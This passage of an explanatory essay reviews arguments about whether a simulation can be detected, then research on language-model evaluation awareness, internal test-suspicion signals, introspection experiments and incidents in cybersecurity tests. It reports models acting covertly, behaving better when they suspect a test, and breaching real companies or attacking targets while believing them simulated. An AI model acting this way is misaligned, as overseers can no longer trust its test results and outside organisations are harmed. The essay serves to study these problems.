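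Encryption could set a more practical limit on what we could find out. Some encryption methods let a computer work on scrambled data without unscrambling it. Wolpert imagines beings who simulate a universe this way and then lose the key. Without an enormous amount of computing, they could see only noise in their own simulation. Its inhabitants would notice nothing, because the same events would happen in the same order under the same laws.

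### The claim that undecidability rules a simulation out

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), Faizal, Krauss and colleagues argue that a simulation of our universe is logically impossible. Many physicists expect a theory of quantum gravity to explain how space and time arise from something more fundamental. The paper treats such a theory as a formal system with a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules of inference. The system must be consistent and able to express ordinary arithmetic.

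Gödel's theorems then imply that some true statements in the system's language, including the statement that the system is consistent, can't be proved within the system. Faizal and colleagues also use Tarski's theorem that the system can't define truth for its own statements, and a theorem by Gregory Chaitin that links unprovability to complexity. They conclude that no algorithmic theory can capture all the facts of physics.

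They add a "truth predicate" to capture the rest, which certifies true statements that no algorithm can derive. They call the enlarged system a Meta-Theory of Everything and hold that it produces the universe. A simulation runs an algorithm, so it could reproduce only the algorithmic part. They therefore call the simulation hypothesis "logically impossible rather than merely implausible".

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, a short independent comment, replies that this confuses what a system can prove with what it can do. No procedure can tell for every Life pattern whether it will ever settle down, but running a pattern only requires applying the rule at each step. Redden says that undecidability would prevent a simulation only if reaching nature's next state required solving an undecidable problem. We have no evidence that it does.

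### From "not provable" to "not computable"

A closer look at the missing step supports Redden. A program could check every proof in Peano arithmetic, one after another, and stop if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, the program never stops, but by Gödel's second theorem the axioms can't prove this. The program can be built as a pattern on a Life board. That world would then have a true fact about its future that Peano arithmetic can't prove, but a laptop could still simulate it step by step.

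The axioms can also prove every fact the laptop needs. The calculation that shows whether a particular square is alive at a particular step is itself a proof. An unprovable statement about the board has to cover infinitely many steps or starting patterns. So a theory that meets Faizal and colleagues' condition about arithmetic is complete for the facts that make up a Life board's history, but incomplete for generalisations about it.

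A single yes-or-no question is always computable, because one of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" gives the right answer, even if nobody can prove which. Only an infinite family of questions can be uncomputable, such as whether each possible program stops. A statement can therefore be unprovable from certain axioms without anything being uncomputable.

Faizal and colleagues also misstate Chaitin's theorem. The theorem says that, above a certain bound, a theory can't prove that any particular string is that complex. They say instead that any statement above a certain complexity is undecidable in the theory. A counterexample is the statement that a number with a billion random digits is equal to itself. The statement is extremely complex, because there is no short way to specify the number, but it has a one-line proof.

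Their strongest evidence comes from physics. Some materials have a gap between their lowest possible energy and the next one up. Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can always tell, from the rules for a material's particles, whether the material has this gap. Naoto Shiraishi and Keiji Matsumoto proved something similar about whether a system of many particles will settle into thermal equilibrium. Faizal and colleagues take results like these as signs that nature itself goes beyond computation.

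But the proof about energy gaps concerns an idealised material that extends forever. A computer with enough time could calculate the energy levels of any finite block. Laboratories contain only finite blocks, and a simulator would need to reproduce only their behaviour. Wolpert argues more generally that undecidable physical properties don't conflict with the physical Church-Turing thesis, because no experiment can measure them. This reply is stronger than the example of Life alone because it addresses the physical cases that the argument relies on.

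Faizal and colleagues also cite an argument by John Lucas and Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can recognise the truth of statements that a formal system can't prove. If our brains do something no algorithm can do, no algorithm could simulate us. But Peano arithmetic can itself prove "if these axioms are consistent, then the Gödel statement is true". A mathematician who asserts the Gödel statement outright is relying on her belief that the axioms are consistent. She may well be right, but a machine could make the same assumption.

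The remaining claim is that the Meta-Theory produces the universe. Faizal and colleagues defined the Meta-Theory to contain truths no algorithm can list, so accepting the claim already means accepting that the universe isn't computable, and the claim can't be used to argue for it. Even if the claim were true, it would rule out only simulators with ordinary computers. Wolpert notes that his results don't cover universes whose computers are more powerful than Turing machines, and beings in such a universe might simulate a world that we could not.

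The physical Church-Turing thesis could still be false. For example, there might be a law that the *n*th star in an endless row shines if and only if the *n*th program eventually stops. No computer could simulate the whole row. Astronomers who lived near it would have some evidence for the law, because whenever they ran a program until it stopped, they would find its star shining. But they could only ever observe a finite number of stars, and some ordinary program contains a list of exactly which of those shine. An uncomputable law might be the best explanation of their records, but they could never rule out that a computer was producing everything they had seen.

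## Language models that judge their own situation

The astronomers beside the endless row of stars were asking about their whole world. Language models, programs that learn from an enormous collection of text how to continue it, more often judge only whether the message they have just received comes from somebody who wants help or from a developer who is testing them.

People use the word "simulation" both for a test of a language model and for a whole simulated world, which makes the two easy to confuse. A model's claim that "this exchange is a test" concerns only a few pages of text, and is compatible with Paris, computers and the model's developers being real. The developers know whether the exchange is a test, so they can mark the claim right or wrong. They can't do this for "my whole world is a simulation", in Bostrom's sense, because that claim would apply to them too and they don't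 know the answer. Nearly all the evidence concerns the first claim. Researchers use the term **evaluation awareness** for a model's judgement, stated or internal, that somebody is testing it.

Unlike a mind that has spent its whole life in a vat, a model has learned from texts written in the outside world, including descriptions of tests. This advantage gives it some idea of what ordinary users and examiners each ask for.

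### Asking models to sort transcripts

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well language models can tell tests from real use. They showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real exchange. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The best model score overall was 0.83, below the 0.92 of a simple human baseline. On transcripts in which a model uses tools to carry out a task, the best model score was 0.95.

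*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The transcripts differ from Needham's, so comparing the two sets of scores doesn't show how much models have improved. But *EvalDetectBench* included several models each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and each developer's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

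The scores depend on how the researchers ask. Li and colleagues used 20 questions, such as whether a user or a grader is likely to receive the output, and picked up to five for each model by trying them on a sample. Giving every model the same five questions lowered some scores by up to 0.08. On two sets of work tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 hardly ever answered "test" when asked about the motive behind the exchange, but did so at least about 90% of the time when asked where the exchange came from. It's hard to say which answer reflected the model's actual judgment.

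Some of what the models respond to has nothing to do with testing. Li and colleagues had six models rate how much coding sessions looked like real use. One of the six had worked on each session. All six models gave their highest ratings to the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5. Which model had worked on the session accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, but it should have made no difference, since every session was real.

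Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one unprompted. This reasoning assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. It also leaves out that a model in the middle of a task can open files, run commands and choose what to look at next, while a model sorting transcripts can only read them.

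### When nobody asks

Models sometimes mention, unprompted, that they might be being tested. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus found an odd sentence in some documents and wrote that somebody might have put it there "to test if I was paying attention". Reasoning models, which write out a *chain of thought* before they answer, do this more often. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of runs in one set of tests. Models that didn't write out their reasoning mentioned evaluations less than 1% of the time.

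Test results are hard to interpret if models behave differently when they suspect a test. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI reported on training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by hiding information from a user. OpenAI's model o3 acted covertly in 13% of test cases before the training and 0.4% after it. But the trained models also mentioned tests more often, and further experiments showed that awareness of being tested reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at recognising tests.

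The same problem affects newer models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, Apollo found that Astra mentioned a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At the highest level, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Astra seldom misbehaved in Apollo's tests, but because of these rates and the short testing period, Apollo didn't consider this substantial evidence about how well aligned Astra is.

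OpenAI also tried to build a test that would look like ordinary work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra write a new last turn. Another language model simulated the responses of any tools Astra used. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI then showed a judge model the simulated and original versions of each run side by side. The judge picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

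### Suspicions that a model keeps to itself

A model might suspect that it is being tested without saying so. As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, and researchers can look for signs of suspicion in these numbers. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this for six models whose inner workings anyone can inspect. They used 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Tim Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt introduced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They calculated the average difference between the numbers the two kinds of prompt produced. This difference defines a direction, and any new prompt can be scored by how far its numbers lie along that direction.

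At the best layer, this score separated ordinary user messages from questions in a test of honesty with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. But when the models answered 1,000 of the test questions, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model had noticed a test. The score didn't predict which answers would contain such a sign. Its correlation with them stayed below 0.19, and for most models a random direction did about as well. However, there were few answers with such a sign to predict.

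Heidari and colleagues then added the direction to the internal activity of four models as the models wrote. Mentions of a test rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so the direction affects what models say about tests. But it may not represent a belief that the model is being tested. User messages and exam questions differ in tone and subject as well as purpose, so a direction found by comparing them could reflect any of these differences. A direction that comes from the words "AI evaluator" might make a model mention evaluators without making it believe that one is present.

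*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for a much more capable model. In the main set of behavioural tests, internal signs suggested that the model was considering the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts. Turn by turn, the results were:

| Sign of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal sign | 9.4% |
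| Internal sign only | 6.5% |
| Words only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Clear internal signs appeared in 6.8% of turns. The model mentioned a test in only about one in 23 of those, so someone who monitored only its words would have missed nearly all of them. The internal method also missed cases, since it found no clear sign in most of the 1.1% of turns where the model did mention a test.

Later models show the same pattern. Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 and says this awareness is "not always verbalized". It also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did.

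Anthropic has also tried damping the internal signs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's finding that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. The model may behave better when it suspects a test, and so behave somewhat worse in real use than its test results suggest. Or wondering whether a request is genuine may be part of how it recognises misuse, in real use as well as in tests. Mowshowitz thinks it shouldn't be hard to find out which. One way to start would be to check how often the signs appear when real users attempt misuse.

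### What a single cue is worth

How confident should a model be when it notices something suspicious? Suppose a certain cue, such as a customer with an implausibly tidy set of files, appears in 30% of tests and 3% of real uses. If the model starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(test | cue) = (0.30 × 0.5) / (0.30 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 0.5) ≈ 91%

The cue multiplies the odds of a test by ten, so the resulting probability depends on the starting odds. If one exchange in 1,000 is a test, the cue raises the probability of a test from 0.1% to about 1%. If the model starts at 50% and the cue is missing, the probability falls to about 42%.

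If a test exactly replays real use, every cue appears as often in tests as in real exchanges, so no cue changes the odds that the model is being tested. A model that starts at a 50% probability of being tested stays there, however capable it is. Rosas and colleagues' exact vat relies on the same result, applied here to a single conversation.

OpenAI's simulation came fairly close to an exact replay. Everything Astra saw before it started to write came from real work, so most of the new cues had to come from the made-up tool responses. Astra might also have noticed that the earlier turns, which other models had written, didn't sound like its own. Li and colleagues tried to remove this sort of trace by having the model that would judge a conversation first rewrite the conversation's last few messages. Even after it rewrote nine messages, the original model's identity still affected the scores.

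A developer could also use OpenAI's figures to infer from a model's suspicions whether a run was simulated. If Astra mentioned being tested in real work as rarely as the earlier models did, a mention would be about 12.6 times as likely in the simulation as in real work. A developer who started at even odds would put the probability of a simulation at 93% after a mention and 48% without one. OpenAI warns that the real work came from a mixture of models, so the true ratio for Astra could be quite different.

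### Could developers keep a capable AI guessing?

Some people hope to make use of a model's uncertainty. Developers would train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this a few times. When they finally released it into the real world, it would suspect another simulation and behave itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, reject this plan in an online supplement to their book, If Anyone Builds It's *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* They expect a capable AI to recognise the real world by several signs:

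- The real world contains a plausible explanation of where the AI came from, and far more computing power than it takes to run the AI.
- If the AI made a superhumanly clever trade on the stock market, a billion trades by human-level minds might follow in response over the next day. Developers could easily fake a billion stupid trades, but they would find it very hard to fake that response.
- The real world would be the first place the AI had seen where simple laws of physics covered everything, including the AI itself. Earlier places would have looked more like a video game with an AI added to it.

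If the signs are as strong as Yudkowsky and Soares think, practice in simulations wouldn't help much. Suppose an AI has been through 999 simulations and, on that basis, starts with odds of 999 to 1 against being in the real world now. It then sees a sign that would appear in the real world 90% of the time and in one simulation in a million. The sign multiplies the odds in favour of the real world by 900,000, to about 900 to 1.

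This is consistent with the theorem that no AI could recognise a vat whose interface was exactly right. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect deny that developers could build such a vat for an AI that can trade on the stock market and study physics.

The argument is strongest for an AI that stays in one place for a long time, remembers where it has been and chooses its own experiments. It's much weaker for a short test. If somebody asks a model to correct 20 lines of code from a recording of real work, no market has time to react, and the code looks the same whether or not anyone will use it. The third sign also requires the AI to remember earlier places, but language models often start a conversation with no memory of previous ones. So an AI could be sure that a real world exists, and know a lot about it, without knowing whether the current request comes from a real user.

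Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the AI might still worry about a larger simulation, run by beings outside our universe. They reply that it would have no particular reason to think those beings cared how it treated humans. The AI couldn't use the signs on their list to determine whether it was in such a simulation, because a complete simulated universe would also contain a stock market, physics and a history of computing.

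### Taking the real world for a test

A model can also make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a simulated one. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during tests. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the models believed these systems were part of a simulated exercise. Evidence to the contrary emerged during the incidents, and Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the three models involved each reacted to it differently.

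The mistaken belief was reasonable at first. Anthropic found the three incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. A model that always assumed it was in an exercise would have been right nearly every time. Even after a model saw evidence 1,000 times as common on real systems as in exercises, the probability that its target was real would be only about 2%.

A model that thinks it is probably in an exercise should still stop and ask somebody if there is a 2% chance that it is breaking into a real company, because attacking a real system does far more harm than interrupting an exercise. The rule "act as if everything is real" would have prevented the damage without requiring the model to judge its situation correctly.

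Realistic tests make this judgement harder. If developers remove everything that distinguishes a test from a real network, models can't behave well just because they recognise a test, but a model that reaches a real network by accident can't tell that it is real. OpenAI's report on Astra mentions both problems. A model that reasons about tests may behave well only because it thinks it is being tested, and a model that acted carelessly may have mistakenly believed that it was in a toy environment.

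The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. All the targets were simulated. Astra often considered in its reasoning that they might be, and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in the simulation.

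If Astra attacked only targets that it had correctly recognised as fake, these runs would be much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones. AISI doesn't yet know whether Astra did this and is running further experiments. It also notes that in earlier incidents, models from companies other than OpenAI wrongly said that parts of their environment were simulated, and then exceeded the limits of the task. So a model's statement that a target is fake is poor evidence that the model would leave a real one alone. The effect of the instructions is more encouraging. The targets were equally fake in both sets of runs, so a suspicion that nothing was real can't have been enough by itself to make Astra attack.

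Since the incidents, Anthropic has raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures about cybersecurity tests.

### Predicting one's own answers

Models also produce claims about themselves, such as what they would do in some situation or what is happening inside them. By Kleene's theorem, a program can have access to its own full text. But a language model's program includes billions of learned numbers, and in ordinary use the model cannot read them.

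In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use the theorem to construct a program that can simulate its own operation and modify itself. They compare today's models with this program and conclude that the models have only "quasi-introspection". There is evidence that models can monitor themselves to some extent, but none that they have complete access to their own workings. Zhang and colleagues say their conclusion is a judgement about present designs and doesn't follow from the theorem. They also don't require a model to hold a copy of every number, since a shorter description might be adequate.

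Even partial self-knowledge would be interesting if it included something an outsider lacked, and Felix Binder and colleagues tested for this in 2024. They trained one model to answer questions about how it would respond to a prompt, for example whether its advice would favour short-term or long-term gains, then trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. If the first model knew itself only through such records, the second should have predicted it equally well, but the first did better. The first model also still predicted itself accurately after the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour. The method worked on simple tasks and failed on more complicated ones.

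This is evidence of an advantage, but the model may have gained it without introspecting. You can predict which city you would name if asked for one by just thinking of a city, while anyone else would have to study you. Similarly, a model might predict its answer by starting to work it out, without representing anything about its own workings. That would explain why its predictions kept up with the changes to its behaviour, and perhaps why it did worse on tasks where the answer takes many steps.

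### Reporting a planted thought

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced a more direct test in 2025, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results. The experimenters find a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters. They tell the model that they may inject such a pattern as a "thought", and ask whether it notices one. They add the pattern to the model's activity on some trials and add nothing on control trials.

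Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time when the experimenters chose the right layer and strength. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) puts their false-alarm rate at about 0%. If half the trials contain an injection, a "yes" is therefore nearly conclusive, but after a "no" there is still a 44% chance that the trial contained one.

Claude Opus 4.1 said that it noticed something before the injection had affected its words in a way that would reveal the concept. This suggests that the model did not work out the answer by reading its own words, as it might have done if injecting "capital letters" into its internal activity had first made it write about shouting.

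Naming the concept is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model with the pattern for "bread" in its activity is likely to say "bread" whatever the question. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* discusses an argument that detection is a better test, since the pattern for "bread" isn't directly connected to the idea of an injected thought. But a disturbance might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) uses a format in which models answer 1 for no injection and 2 for an injection, which avoids the word "yes".

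*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports an extensive replication in open models, with controls for the models' tendency to answer "yes", both in general and in this experiment specifically. The results varied a good deal with the wording of the prompt, but some evidence of introspection remained after all the controls. The paper also separates the ability to notice an injection from the ability to identify the injected concept, and examines whether that concept influenced the models' wrong guesses.

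*Latent Introspection* (2026) examines the probabilities that open models assign to possible answers, which can reveal more than the answer a model gives. The experimenters injected one of nine concepts into a model. Identifying it with certainty would require about 3.2 bits of information, and the probabilities contained up to 1.66 bits. The signal was weaker in the last layers of all three models, so a model's answers may reflect less than its earlier layers detect. Instructions had inconsistent effects. A document about introspection helped Qwen-32B but lowered Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A single success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the exact prompt.

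Extra training can raise the 20% rate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Rivera and Africa (2026), whose models, after a small amount of extra training, detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms. None of the concepts in these trials had appeared in the training. Such a model can detect one kind of disturbance well, which could be useful, though it is much less than the complete self-observation that Breuer's theorem rules out.

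A model that could notice interference with its internal activity could use that ability to check its suspicions about its surroundings. When Heidari and colleagues added a direction to their models' internal activity, the models talked more about tests, although nothing in the conversation had changed. A model that noticed such interference only one time in five would usually mistake the resulting suspicion for its own conclusion about the conversation.
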